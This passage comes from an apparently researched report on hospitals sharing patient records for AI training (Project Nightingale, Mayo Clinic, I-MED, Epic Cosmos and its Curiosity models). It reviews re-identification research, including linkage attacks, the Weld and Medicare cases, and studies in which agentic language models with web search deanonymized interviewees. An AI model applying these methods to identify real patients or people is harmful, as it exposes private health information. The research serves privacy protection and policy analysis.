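British regulators had faulted the Royal Free's similar arrangement partly because developing an app was not direct care. HIPAA does not limit hospitals to direct care, and they may also use records to improve quality. The harder question was whether Google was developing software for Ascension or for itself. Merrill Foto News' *"Project Nightingale" now facing federal inquiry* reported Google's statement that it could use the data only for its services to Ascension and would not combine them with its consumer data. This promise covered the records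 but did not clearly settle whether Google could reuse a model trained on them, or apply what its engineers had learned to products for other hospitals.

The Office for Civil Rights opened its inquiry on 12 November 2019. It told reporters it wanted to learn more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records" and make sure the companies had followed HIPAA, according to The Independent's *Project Nightingale*. Leaders of a House committee also demanded answers, and a group of senators considered Google's reply to them incomplete.

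No result of the federal inquiry appears to have become public, so it is not publicly known whether the government accepted the companies' interpretation of HIPAA. In July 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers asked HHS for its questions to the two companies and their answers. The correspondence in Feathers (2021), *Project Nightingale investigation documents*, ends with the request still "In Process".

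### The Mayo Clinic's platform

The Mayo Clinic, a large academic hospital system based in Minnesota, announced a ten-year partnership with Google in September 2019, two months before the news about Nightingale. The National Academy of Medicine's *Case Study* (2022), which relies on interviews with two Mayo executives, compares the arrangement to renting a storage unit in a building that Google owns, with Mayo holding the only key. Google cannot open the records on its own or combine them with data from Gmail, Maps or its search engine.

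Mayo keeps two copies of its patient records. No outside company has access to the copy that identifies patients, which is for Mayo's own use. Companies can apply to use the de-identified copy to train a new model or test an existing one. Under this arrangement, which Mayo calls "data behind glass", they may take away the finished model or analysis but not the records.

De-identifying the structured data, such as diagnoses and test results, took from January to April 2020. Mayo required each patient's data to match at least ten people in the database, which is *k*-anonymity with a *k* of 10. The notes were much harder and took until August. Staff had to find phone numbers typed without the usual punctuation, and phrases such as "this senator" or "a star quarterback" that could identify a patient. Mayo then had an outside expert certify the result.

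A Mayo committee reviews access requests and reports to the board of governors. Partners may not combine the records with other data that would make re-identification more likely, and the system blocks connections that Mayo has not approved. Maneesh Goyal, the platform's chief operating officer, told MedCity News that users cannot see individual records and that "we check everything that goes out of the system". Eleven patients from the Rochester area sit on a board that advises on uses of health data, and they can speak for patients in general, though this is not the same as asking each patient for permission.

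Other hospitals can join a network called Connect. According to Mayo Clinic Platform, each hospital's de-identified records never leave its own computers, and companies analyze the data across the network without pooling them. This is a form of federated learning, in which the model goes to each institution's data.

Mayo relies less than Chicago on a company's promise not to misuse records, because the company never takes a copy. Mayo can also audit what outsiders do and withdraw their access. But the finished model leaves Mayo's systems, and it could contain details memorized from individual patients. Patients' privacy therefore depends heavily on how well Mayo checks the models.

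### What the hospitals received in return

The legal route a hospital uses to share data affects what it can charge. HIPAA restricts payment for protected health information but sets no price limit on de-identified data. A hospital that hires a business associate is usually the customer and receives a service rather than payment for its data.

| Hospital | What it received | What the company gained |
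|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | A perpetual license to use the trained models for internal research | Records for research, and all rights to the resulting software, according to Dinerstein |
| UCSF | No fee | Records for research that could lead to commercial products |
| Ascension | Cloud storage, office software and AI tools | A large customer, and experience with identifiable records |
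| Mayo Clinic | Google's AI tools, engineers and security expertise | For Google, a ten-year partnership; for outside developers, a place to train and test models |

Atul Butte, who led UCSF's side of the work, told Stat that it had been "way too early" to charge Google for what seemed a short research project. But a hospital has the most bargaining power before it hands over a copy of its records. By 2017, Google had applied for a patent on a system for predicting medical events from health records, and Dinerstein cited this as evidence that the company had commercial plans from the start. Chicago's license did not let the university use the models commercially, and the court's opinion does not mention the university getting a share of any future profits.

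Mayo can keep negotiating because companies must return to it for access. Mayo Clinic Platform uses the word "customers" for developers who train models on its network. A newer program, Orchestrate, offers drug and device companies de-identified data and help from Mayo's doctors and researchers. In September 2026, Mayo gave 12 AI startups multiyear access to clinical data and expertise, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*.

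Two other agreements from 2026 go beyond supplying data to outside developers. In June, Mayo and Microsoft announced that they would build a frontier model for health care, meaning one of the most capable models available (Olsen, 2026, *Mayo's latest AI bet*). Google's ten-year partnership evidently did not prevent Mayo from working with a direct competitor. In September, Mayo and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher said they would create a company called Precure to produce molecular data on a large population for developing tests and treatments (Taylor, 2026, *Mayo Clinic, Thermo Fisher partner to create biomedical database*). A hospital that owns part of such a company can profit if the company's products succeed, which Chicago's research license did not allow. But ownership also gives the hospital a financial interest in how widely the company uses the data, while the hospital is responsible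 for protecting patients.

In December 2026 Google launched MedGemma 2, an open model trained to interpret health records (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). Hospitals that can build their own tools from an open model may have less need to trade their patients' records for a license to Google's technology.

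## How often de-identified patients have been identified again

Matt Dinerstein lost his case against Google partly because he could only allege that someone might identify him from his hospital records. Experiments on that risk have had very different results. One researcher found the records of 43% of the patients she looked for, while other researchers correctly identified about one patient in 7,500. The experiments measured different things, and only the second used data that met HIPAA's standard for de-identification.

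### How a linkage attack works

Patients are usually re-identified through a linkage attack, which combines two datasets. One contains medical details without names, and the other, such as a voter list, contains names. The attacker searches the fields that both datasets share, typically birth date, sex and postal code, for a combination that occurs only once in each. Joining those two records links the person's name to their medical details.

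The attack depends on how many people share the same birth date, sex and ZIP code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made a rough calculation in 1997, which she describes in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*. Multiplying 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life gives 56,940 combinations, but the average five-digit ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents.

A formula that Benitez and Malin use in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* turns this into an expected number of unique people. Suppose a town has *n* residents and *b* equally common combinations. Any other resident has a 1/*b* chance of sharing Ruth Calder's combination, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/*b*) multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. Every resident has the same chance of being unique, so the expected number of unique residents is:

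*n* × (1 − 1/*b*)^(*n* − 1)

Safe Harbor removes the day and month of birth and shortens the ZIP code to three digits. The table shows the formula's results for a town of 25,000 before and after this change, assuming the town makes up its whole three-digit ZIP area. Most of these areas have more people, which would further protect patients.

| | Birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code | Birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code |
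|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 | 2 × 78 = 156 |
| Average residents per combination | 0.44 | 160 |
| Expected unique residents | About 16,100 (64%) | Practically none |

Real towns are less even. Few people live to 91, so Ruth would almost certainly be the only woman in her ZIP code with her exact birth date. This is why Safe Harbor puts everyone aged 90 or older into one group. Uneven populations also help explain why Sweeney estimated that 0.04% of Americans, rather than none, remain unique on the coarser fields.

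Sweeney tested her idea on William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. The state was about to share medical data on its employees widely, without names but with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. She bought the voter list for Weld's city, Cambridge, for $20. Weld was the only one of its 54,805 voters with his combination of the three, and only one record in the medical file matched it. The case strongly influenced HIPAA's Privacy Rule, and Safe Harbor requires birth dates and ZIP codes to be made less precise.

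The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones questioned the standard account of this attack in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). A voter list leaves out residents who have not registered, so a medical record that matches only one voter may belong to an unregistered resident. Barth-Jones (2020) wrote that exact linkage puts people at definite risk only if they are unique both in the released data and in the whole population.

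### Attacks that found patients

Washington State charged $50 for a file of all 648,384 hospital stays there in 2011. The file had no names or street addresses, but it gave each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney searched newspapers for people who had been hospitalized, mostly after road accidents and assaults. For 35 of 81 people (43%), exactly one record matched the news story, and an independent party confirmed all 35 matches. Besides the incidents reported in the newspapers, the records included references to venereal disease and drug dependency.

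These 81 people were much easier to find than most patients because a newspaper had already published their names, ages and injuries, so the result does not mean that Sweeney could have identified 43% of the whole file. It was still a serious failure for the state, which afterwards limited the detailed version to applicants who pass a review. HIPAA does not cover states when they publish such data. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a follow-up study of Maine and Vermont, notes that only three of the 33 states that sold or shared hospital data in 2013 met the HIPAA standard.

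In August 2016, Australia's federal Department of Health put 30 years of medical and pharmacy bills online for anyone to download. The bills covered 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. The department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, deleted some rare events, and shifted every date by a random amount of up to two weeks. It left in each patient's year of birth, sex and state, and a code for every service and prescription.

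Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers within weeks, after which the department took the file down (*Health Data in an Open World*, 2017). They then showed that they could find patients without decrypting anything. Teague first looked for herself. The file had 17,310 women born in her year, of whom 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, 23 of them in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates. She was not in the file, but she would have been easy to find if she had been.

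More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique pattern of childbirths. The researchers calculated that moving the dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 of them unique, while making the data much less useful for studying pregnancy.

They also ran 43 searches based on what Wikipedia and news stories reported about well-known mothers, footballers and politicians. Seven produced a single match, and the researchers thought three or four of these were probably right. They had been fairly confident of another match, between a senator who had tuberculosis and a man of the right age who was tested for it at that time. But separate billing figures showed four such tests in that state and age group in the same period, and the match turned out to be false.

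According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces privacy law, found the patients "not reasonably identifiable", although the researchers had already identified several. The attorney general tried to make re-identification a crime but failed.

Critics of such studies often point out that a person who is unique in a sample may match someone outside it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) addressed this objection in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. Their statistical model estimates from partial data whether someone is unique in the whole population. In tests on 210 populations, it rated a random unique person as more likely to be unique than a random non-unique person 84% to 97% of the time. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would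 be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. So leaving most of the population out of a file does little to protect the people in it, although an attacker must still know those 15 facts about a person and the file must contain them.

Medical images can also identify people, because software can reconstruct a face from a scan of the head. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic drew attention to this in 2019. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025), by Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, reports that Microsoft's commercial face-recognition software has since matched brain scans to photographs with up to 98% accuracy. Microsoft now restricts access to the software, and researchers can remove the face from a scan before sharing it.

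In these tests, the software had to match a photograph of a volunteer to that person's scan in a limited set. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* points out that this is much easier than taking an unknown scan and searching the world's population for its owner. A neighbor or employer who already suspects that someone took part in a study would face the easier task. Safe Harbor bans full-face photographs and "comparable" images, but it isn't clear whether a brain scan counts as comparable.

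### Tests on data that met the HIPAA standard

The figure of one in 7,500 comes from a study by Kwok and Lafky that HHS commissioned. They compared 15,000 admission records from a regional hospital, de-identified under Safe Harbor, with a marketing company's data on 30,000 people. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* reports that the comparison produced 20 apparent matches, of which two (0.013% of the records) were correct. An attacker who could not check the matches would also have attached the wrong name to 18 patients.

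Benitez and Malin used census data to compare Safe Harbor with the limited data set, the kind of file that the University of Chicago gave Google. They first assumed an attacker who knows the demographic details of everyone in a state. Depending on the state, between 0.01% and 0.25% of residents would be unique under Safe Harbor, compared with 10% to 60% in a limited data set.

They then replaced this all-knowing attacker with one who has only the state's voter list. In Ohio, 18.7% of residents were unique in a limited data set, but an attacker with the voter list could single out only 0.002%, because the list gave only a county and year of birth. Virginia's list was free and more detailed, and they estimated that it made over three million re-identifications possible. In West Virginia, the attacker could expect to pay $17,000 for a list that would identify one person in Safe Harbor data.

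The published figures differ so much mainly because some count patients who are unique in a file and others count patients who were actually identified. To identify a unique patient, an attacker must find the same details next to a name, and for many patients no such list is available. The data also differed. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, with an average success rate of 26%, or 34% for those on health data. Only two of the 14 used data that met a recognized standard for de-identification, and only one of these, Kwok and Lafky's, involved health records. The Weld and Washington files would both have failed Safe Harbor, the Weld file because it included full birth dates and ZIP codes.

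The averages are weak evidence. Many of the attacks were on small datasets, and the margin of error for health data ran from zero to 74%. El Emam and colleagues pointed out that researchers may not publish failed attempts, while someone who identifies patients for profit has good reason to keep it secret. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works. In a *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors did consulting work on de-identification.

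Sweeney objected that Kwok and Lafky had merely repeated her attack on Weld, using data that the government had altered to prevent that attack. A different attack might have worked better, and Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tried one in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, using data from a study of household pollution in California. Two of them tried to identify the participants, while the others held the names and checked the answers.

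The attackers first used published results from the pollution study to work out which neighborhood each record came from. For one neighborhood of 450 homes, they bought the property tax register for $35 and matched it to the study's records using details such as number of bedrooms and floor area. A commercial data broker supplied the names of people who had lived at each address. With exact birth years, which Safe Harbor allows, the attackers correctly named eight of the 32 participants in that neighborhood (25%). When the records gave birth years only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, they named one.

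Hospital records rarely mention floor area, and 32 people in one small neighborhood are a much easier target than a state's patients. But the experiment exposed a weakness in Safe Harbor, which largely relies on the hospital to notice identifying details that are not on the rule's list. Kwok and Lafky's low figure applies to attacks that use age, sex and location, so it is not a good estimate for records that contain many other details an outsider could look up. Deven McGraw, then a senior privacy official at HHS, replied to Sweeney that "zero risk" had never been the aim, according to Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*.

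### Doctors' notes and language models

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out that none of the attacks on health data in El Emam's review involved clinical notes. These notes are now among the most valuable material for training language models, but software must find the identifiers in ordinary prose before it can remove them.

How well software finds names in medical notes can depend on where the notes come from. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from elsewhere, while older tools that rely on dictionaries found 97%. Even 97% would leave 30,000 names in a collection that contained a million. Large language models may do better, but the strongest ones run on outside companies'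 servers, and hospitals' rules and contracts often forbid sending unprocessed notes there.

The measured error rates may also be too low. Researchers score these tools against notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand, so a name that both the people and the tool miss does not count as an error. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the human markers had missed.

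A note can also help identify a patient after every name has been removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, give the example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage, from which a reader can infer that she is a woman and probably lives somewhere affluent. They tested such inferences on 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. After removing identifiers with Philter, a widely used program, they trained a small language model to predict six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the month and year of the note.

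The model recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time, but Safe Harbor lets a hospital state the patient's sex, so this was not a failure of de-identification. Its predictions of the patient's borough are more revealing. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction 100%, the model scored 83% from the original notes, 78% from the processed notes and 59% from the diagnosis alone. Philter may have missed some place names, which would have helped the model with the processed notes, but that could not explain the score based only on diagnoses.

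Jiang and colleagues then used the predictions to search a database of patients and picked one match at random. At best, this identified the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact. In a public collection of about 50,000 patients, the same rate would expose roughly 170 people.

This is much higher than Kwok and Lafky's 0.013%, but the two attacks are not directly comparable. Jiang's team assumed that the attacker had a database of every patient at the hospital and could train the model on notes with the correct answers attached. Few outsiders have either. But their attack ended by picking a patient at random from the final group, and an attacker who could look people up online might do better.

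Language models with web search can now do that lookup, although the tests so far have used interviews rather than medical notes. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (January 2026), Li used ordinary commercial tools to link six of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific publications. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li then built a larger test with 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best systems named 47% to 48% of these people, with a limit of ten searches each. The systems also labeled their answers by confidence, and 89% to 97% of the confident answers from the six strongest were right. An attacker could therefore use the labels to discard most of the false matches that had spoiled earlier attacks.

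Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that the systems had been able to identify. At least one system still identified the interview in 85% of cases.

Few patients have publicized themselves online like the people in this test. Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of the 1,250 real interviews they examined, or 3.4%. Ruth Calder probably has no web page, but her admission note records that she ran the only pharmacy in town for forty years, and a local newspaper may well have written about her when she retired. A program that looks for names and numbers could easily leave the sentence about the pharmacy in her note.

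### I-MED and Harrison.ai

Australia's privacy regulator has considered how much risk of re-identification the law should allow when a company trains AI on patients' scans. I-MED, the country's largest radiology network, formed a joint venture called Annalise.ai with the AI company Harrison.ai to build software that helps radiologists read scans. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai somewhat under 30 million imaging studies (including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds) and a similar number of radiologists' reports.

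I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. Its privacy policy mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", according to the University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*. After journalists revealed the arrangement in September 2024, some angry patients reportedly began to avoid the company's clinics.

The OAIC started inquiries the next day. Australian law generally requires consent before a company uses health information for an unrelated purpose, but only if the information is about someone who is "reasonably identifiable". I-MED argued that its data no longer were. OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, lists what the company had done:

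- separated the patient data from the rest of its records
- scanned the records with text-recognition software
- replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with codes, using a technique called hashing
- moved dates at random within a set number of years
- merged unusual values into larger groups
- blacked out text in the images and near their edges

Some identifiers remained in the data. Annalise.ai found that it had received personal information by mistake in what the OAIC calls "a very small number" of cases, though the report does not give the figure. Annalise.ai reported the cases to I-MED, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. OAIC staff also looked at samples of the data and found nothing that identified a patient.

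Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind decided that the data were de-identified and closed the inquiries without action. The legal test was whether the risk of re-identification was very low in the circumstances, including the cost and difficulty of an attack. The contract was also important because it required Annalise.ai to keep the data in a secure environment and forbade it to pass them on or do anything that would make patients identifiable.

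This makes the decision easier to defend than the OAIC's view of the Medicare files in 2016. Anyone could download those files and compare them with news stories for as long as they liked, whereas Annalise.ai was a single known recipient that could lose its contract. The same scans might not have counted as de-identified if I-MED had published them.

However, the OAIC did not report any attempt to re-identify patients, and searching samples for names is a weak test of whether someone could link the records to other data. None of the six steps would remove a face from a CT scan of the head, and the report does not discuss that risk. The inquiry also covered only the data Annalise.ai received, not whether a model trained on them could reveal patients' details. Kind called the case an example of good privacy practice, but the report says it is not an endorsement of I-MED and that the OAIC could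 still open a full investigation.

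## Epic's Cosmos database and the Curiosity models

Epic Systems, a software company in Verona, Wisconsin, makes the systems in which many American hospitals keep patients' records. Since 2018 it has collected copies of those records, without names, in a database called Cosmos. The database now covers 310 million patients and 2,334 hospitals, according to Epic's *Cosmos*.

The Mayo Clinic and I-MED gave outside developers access to their patients' records, whereas Epic both supplies the records and develops the models. It gets the records from its customers under a license that each participating organization accepts. Epic has used them to train a family of models, now called Curiosity, that simulate what could happen to a patient next. HIPAA does not require a hospital to ask its patients before joining Cosmos.

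### How a record gets into Cosmos

*The Cosmos Collaborative* (Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues, 2021) is the first formal description of the database. A hospital that joins sends its older records in stages. After that, its system sends updates after events such as the end of a visit or the arrival of a test result. The data travel over Care Everywhere, a network that Epic's customers already use to exchange records of patients they share.

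The hospital's system leaves out names and most other direct identifiers. It also converts the patient's Care Everywhere number into a hash, a string of characters that cannot be converted back into the number. The same number always produces the same hash, so Epic can merge Ruth Calder's records from her hospital with those from a clinic in another state. In principle, someone who had the original numbers could hash them and look for matches, unless the system adds a secret value before hashing. The license forbids Epic from identifying patients.

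Epic receives diagnoses, drugs, test results, vital signs and family history, as well as answers to questions about alcohol, sexual activity, money problems and violence by a partner. In 2021 hospitals did not send free text from doctors' notes, so the line about Ruth's pharmacy would not have reached Epic. That may be changing, as Yale School of Public Health's *Epic Cosmos* (2025), a guide for researchers, lists clinical notes among the available data, although it does not specify whether this means the full text.

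### Turning patients' histories into tokens

Epic developed its models with researchers from Microsoft and Yale. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the work and calls the models Comet. The team selected adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years, and used their records from January 2012 to April 2025. This left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events. The team trained the models on 90% of the patients and kept the other 10% for testing.

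Comet does not read prose. A program first converts each patient's history into tokens, which are units from a fixed list of 7,105, and puts them in order of time. If Epic trained a later version on Ruth's hospital stay, her sequence might include:

- her sex, race and age at her first recorded visit, to within five years
- the start of an emergency visit, the department and her complaint
- "S72", "00" and "1A", the three parts of a diagnosis code for a broken right hip
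- a hemoglobin test, followed by a token for the tenth of all results into which 9.8 falls
- "B01", "AF" and "02", the three parts of the code for apixaban
- tokens for the time between events, in ranges from "1-5 minutes" to "3-6 months"
- the end of the visit

Comet is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. It has the same architecture as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the team started training from random numbers, so Comet learned nothing from ordinary text. The three versions have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

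The largest Curiosity model was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, but the training set contained only about 136 billion, so the model processed each patient's history about 12 times on average. This repetition can make a model more likely to memorize individual records.

The team also found that, for a computing budget *C*, the best number of parameters grows roughly as *C*^0.520 and the best number of training tokens as *C*^0.512. With 100 times the computing, a developer should therefore use about 11 times as many of each. The best ratio was around 1,000 tokens per parameter. This gives Epic a practical reason to want more records and more kinds of data, and Waxler and colleagues list notes, images, genetic variants and children's records as possible additions.

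### Simulated futures

To make a prediction, Comet takes a patient's history up to a chosen moment and generates a plausible next event. It adds that event to the history, generates another, and continues until it has produced a possible future. It then starts again from the same moment. Because each step involves chance, the futures differ. The team generated between 20 and 80 of them per patient in most tests, and estimated the probability of an event as:

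(futures in which the event happens in time) ÷ (futures in which it happens in time, or which reach the end of the period without it)

Suppose Comet generates 60 two-year futures for Ruth after she goes home. She breaks another bone in six of them and gets through the two years without a fracture in 50. The other four stop early because the model reaches its token limit, so they do not count. Her estimated risk of another fracture is 6 ÷ 56, or about 11%. The same 60 futures can also be used to estimate her risk of a stroke or a return to the hospital, or the number of visits she will need, without further training.

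### Where simpler models did better

The team compared Comet on 78 tasks with models trained for one task each. The strongest of these was usually XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It used only counts of the events in a patient's history, not their order. The table shows results for the largest version of Comet, using the same ranking score as Google's hospital study except where another measure is given.

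| Task | Largest Comet model against the best specialized model |
|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | Better on most tasks |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | As good or better on 6 of 10 |
| Diagnoses after a change in treatment for high cholesterol or other blood fats | Worse on every one |
| Flare-ups of chronic illness, such as asthma attacks | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of six diseases | Better on 1 of 6 |
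| Return to the hospital within 30 days | Better, 77.0% against 71.7% |
| Number of visits in the next year | Smaller average error |

Waxler and colleagues could not explain the poor results for patients with high cholesterol. The results for the six first diagnoses may be partly due to the small number of simulations. Each disease affected fewer than 1.5% of patients, but with 60 simulated futures the lowest risk above zero that Comet can estimate is about 1.7%, so many patients get the same score. Comet did better on all six with another measure, which puts more weight on whether the patients flagged as high-risk develop the disease.

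Comet was also tested on telling apart diseases with similar symptoms. Among nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, it flagged the correct disease more often than any other in every group of patients. It did less well on joint and immune diseases, where it flagged most patients for osteoarthritis at some point, whatever they turned out to have. Even the successes are hard to interpret, because a doctor who already suspects pancreatic cancer may order tests for it. Those tests appear in the record, so the model's prediction may reflect the doctor's suspicion.

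One general model matched dozens of specialized ones, which is a strong result, and larger versions nearly always did better than smaller ones. But a hospital that wants to predict a single outcome may do as well with a much cheaper method. All the tests used past records, and the team did not check whether accuracy differed between groups of patients.

Epic has since renamed the models Curiosity, and its description of them refers to the same paper and 78 tests. In February 2026 the company released Curiosity to researchers at organizations that take part in Cosmos, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026). It plans to evaluate each use separately before showing clinicians summaries of the simulations during their work.

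### What a hospital agrees to

ECU Health, a health system in North Carolina, passes on its copy of the *Cosmos License Agreement* to organizations that use Epic's software through it. The copy is undated, but it describes Cosmos as covering almost 250 million patients, so it is not the newest version. Acumen, a company that supplies Epic's software to medical practices, has later terms in its *Epic Pass-Through Terms and Third Party Software and Data* (2025). Other hospitals' contracts may differ from both.

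In ECU Health's copy of the agreement, the hospital gives Epic and the other users of Cosmos a "perpetual and irrevocable license" to its data. The permitted purposes include better patient care, new knowledge, and use by Epic and its affiliated companies "to improve software and support". This clause does not mention AI, but Epic could reasonably read it as covering a model built into its products.

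Epic, its affiliated companies and the customers that contribute data can use Cosmos. Government agencies can use it with a formal investigation or a binding court order. Anyone else needs permission from Epic and the Cosmos Governing Council. Consultants and other outside companies need a recommendation from the council and the agreement of Epic and most participants.

Hospitals may freely use Cosmos for research they fund themselves, but they need approval for studies with outside funding. Under the license, Cosmos is not intended for research done mainly for commercial gain. Epic may use the data to improve the software it sells, so this restriction falls mostly on its customers.

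The rules ban selling Cosmos data or access to it. But under the license, Epic can charge the outside funder of a private study and promises to share part of the money with contributing organizations. According to a Dartmouth Health form (2026), Epic charges about 12% of the project's total budget for externally funded research.

A fee set as a percentage of the budget does not clearly qualify as the cost-based fee that HIPAA allows for research, though Epic says the fees pay to keep Cosmos running. HIPAA's limit on fees does not apply if the researchers use only de-identified data.

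A hospital that contributes records to Cosmos gets access to everyone else's. A court that followed Judge Pallmeyer's reasoning in the *Dinerstein* case could ask whether this access is a payment for the records, but it might also see a shared research database as quite different from a deal with one company.

Epic agrees to protect the data in Cosmos, to report improper uses it learns about, and not to identify or contact patients. Users must not try to identify patients, doctors or hospitals, and must not download, copy or screenshot the data. They also may not use Cosmos for advertising or publish market comparisons of hospitals.

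The hospital declares that it has "determined" that it may disclose the data. It is responsible for this decision because it is in the best position to know the laws and policies that apply to it. If a state law required consent for some kinds of information, the hospital would have to notice this and leave that information out.

A hospital can stop contributing at any time, but the data it has already sent stay in Cosmos. The stated reason is that researchers must be able to continue and recheck their studies. Epic promises to return or destroy the data if it closes Cosmos. The 2025 terms keep these arrangements, so a hospital that switches to another record supplier loses access to Cosmos, while its former patients' records remain there.

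**The Governing Council.** Participating organizations elect the council, which now has 15 members. Changes to the rules need a majority of the council and Epic's approval, so either can block a change. But Epic can revise the council's operating procedures on its own, and under the Acumen terms it can also modify the main Cosmos terms for all participants. The rules describe the members as representatives of "the Epic community" and do not reserve a seat for patients. Daniella Meeker, one of the scientists behind Comet, listed the council as one of her affiliations.

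The hospital must defend Epic and the council against claims by its own patients that are connected with the oversight of Cosmos, even claims that Epic was negligent. If Ruth Calder sued Epic over its handling of a user who had broken the rules, her hospital might have to pay for Epic's defense, as far as state law allowed. The clause would apply less clearly if she sued over a data theft unrelated to oversight.

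The license caps Epic's total liability to the hospital for everything connected with Cosmos at $100,000, or ten cents per patient for a hospital with a million patients. The 2025 terms have the same limit. The cap does not cover claims by patients, who have not signed the license.

The Acumen terms also let Epic decide whether software and models that researchers build inside Cosmos can be used elsewhere. Epic will refuse if they include Cosmos data or anything derived from it. The terms do not specify whether a trained model counts as derived from its training data. If it does, a university could not use a model it trained in Cosmos anywhere else, although a company can take away a model it trains on Mayo's platform. Epic may provide its own tools "either within or outside of Cosmos".

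### Limited or de-identified?

Epic's public descriptions of Cosmos differ from the contracts on whether the data is de-identified. Under both sets of terms, hospitals send Epic a limited data set, which is still protected health information. But Epic's *Cosmos Governance* says that users can access "only fully deidentified data", and the Comet team also calls the records de-identified.

According to Epic's internal guide, *Overview of Cosmos* (2023), the company keeps the limited data set on its own servers and makes a second, de-identified version from it. Most users search the limited data set with a tool called SlicerDicer, which returns only totals and averages and hides any count below 11. Researchers with extra training can study individual patients' records in the de-identified version, on a virtual computer from which they cannot export data.

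The table shows what Epic changes in between.

| Detail | What the hospital sends | De-identified version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | State, county and five-digit ZIP code | "United States" or "non-United States" |
| Dates of treatment | Exact | Moved by up to 30 days, by the same amount for all of a patient's dates |
| An adult's date of birth | Exact | Moved in the same way, then changed to January 1 of that year |
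| Marital status and preferred language | Kept | Removed |
| Answers on education, income and food | Kept | Removed |
| Score for the social vulnerability of the patient's area | Exact | Randomly altered |
| Codes for publicly known events, such as natural disasters | Kept | Removed |
| The hospital that sent the record | Known to Epic | Removed |

Epic therefore has good reason to call the second version de-identified, but that description does not fit everything in Cosmos. On the Dartmouth Health form from July 2026, researchers still indicate whether they will use full ZIP codes or full dates, and both choices are labeled "limited dataset".

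Epic designed the changes with Privacy Analytics, the company founded by Khaled El Emam, under HIPAA's Expert Determination test. Privacy Analytics says in a promotional case study, *Cosmos*, that strict controls on users let Epic keep details it would otherwise have had to remove, such as the links between mothers and babies.

Epic's changes to the records would protect patients much less if anyone could download the file. In the Australian Medicare data, even shifting dates by 90 days would have left thousands of women with unique patterns of childbirth. Epic shifts dates by 30 days at most and keeps the intervals between them. It also removes the patient's state, but it relies heavily on keeping the records in a closed system and on users obeying the rules.

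The distinction also affects which part of HIPAA allows Epic to train models. HIPAA permits the use of a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations. Research fits Cosmos best, since the license refers to advancing knowledge and the Comet team published its methods. Developing Epic's commercial software is harder to fit into any of the three, because "operations" generally means the hospital's own work.

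De-identification offers an easier route, because HIPAA does not limit the use of de-identified data. Epic probably took this route, since it says it trained Curiosity on de-identified records. It would still have needed its customers' permission to de-identify the records. ECU Health's copy does not mention de-identification, but the 2025 terms define a "De-identified Version" of the data.

This route depends on the expert's conclusion that the risk of re-identification is very small, which assumed a closed system with vetted users. A model that clinicians consult during ordinary visits would have far more users than the database. The case study does not discuss trained models, so it is unclear whether the expert considered what they might reveal.

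### Whether a patient can refuse

Hospitals choose whether to join Cosmos. According to UC Davis Health's *Epic Cosmos*, the health system joined in late 2024 and allows its staff to use the data only for research. Advocate Health joined more recently, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Advocate Health Adopts Epic Cosmos* (2026). Tarabichi and colleagues call the arrangement "all or none", because a participating hospital cannot contribute to some studies and stay out of others.

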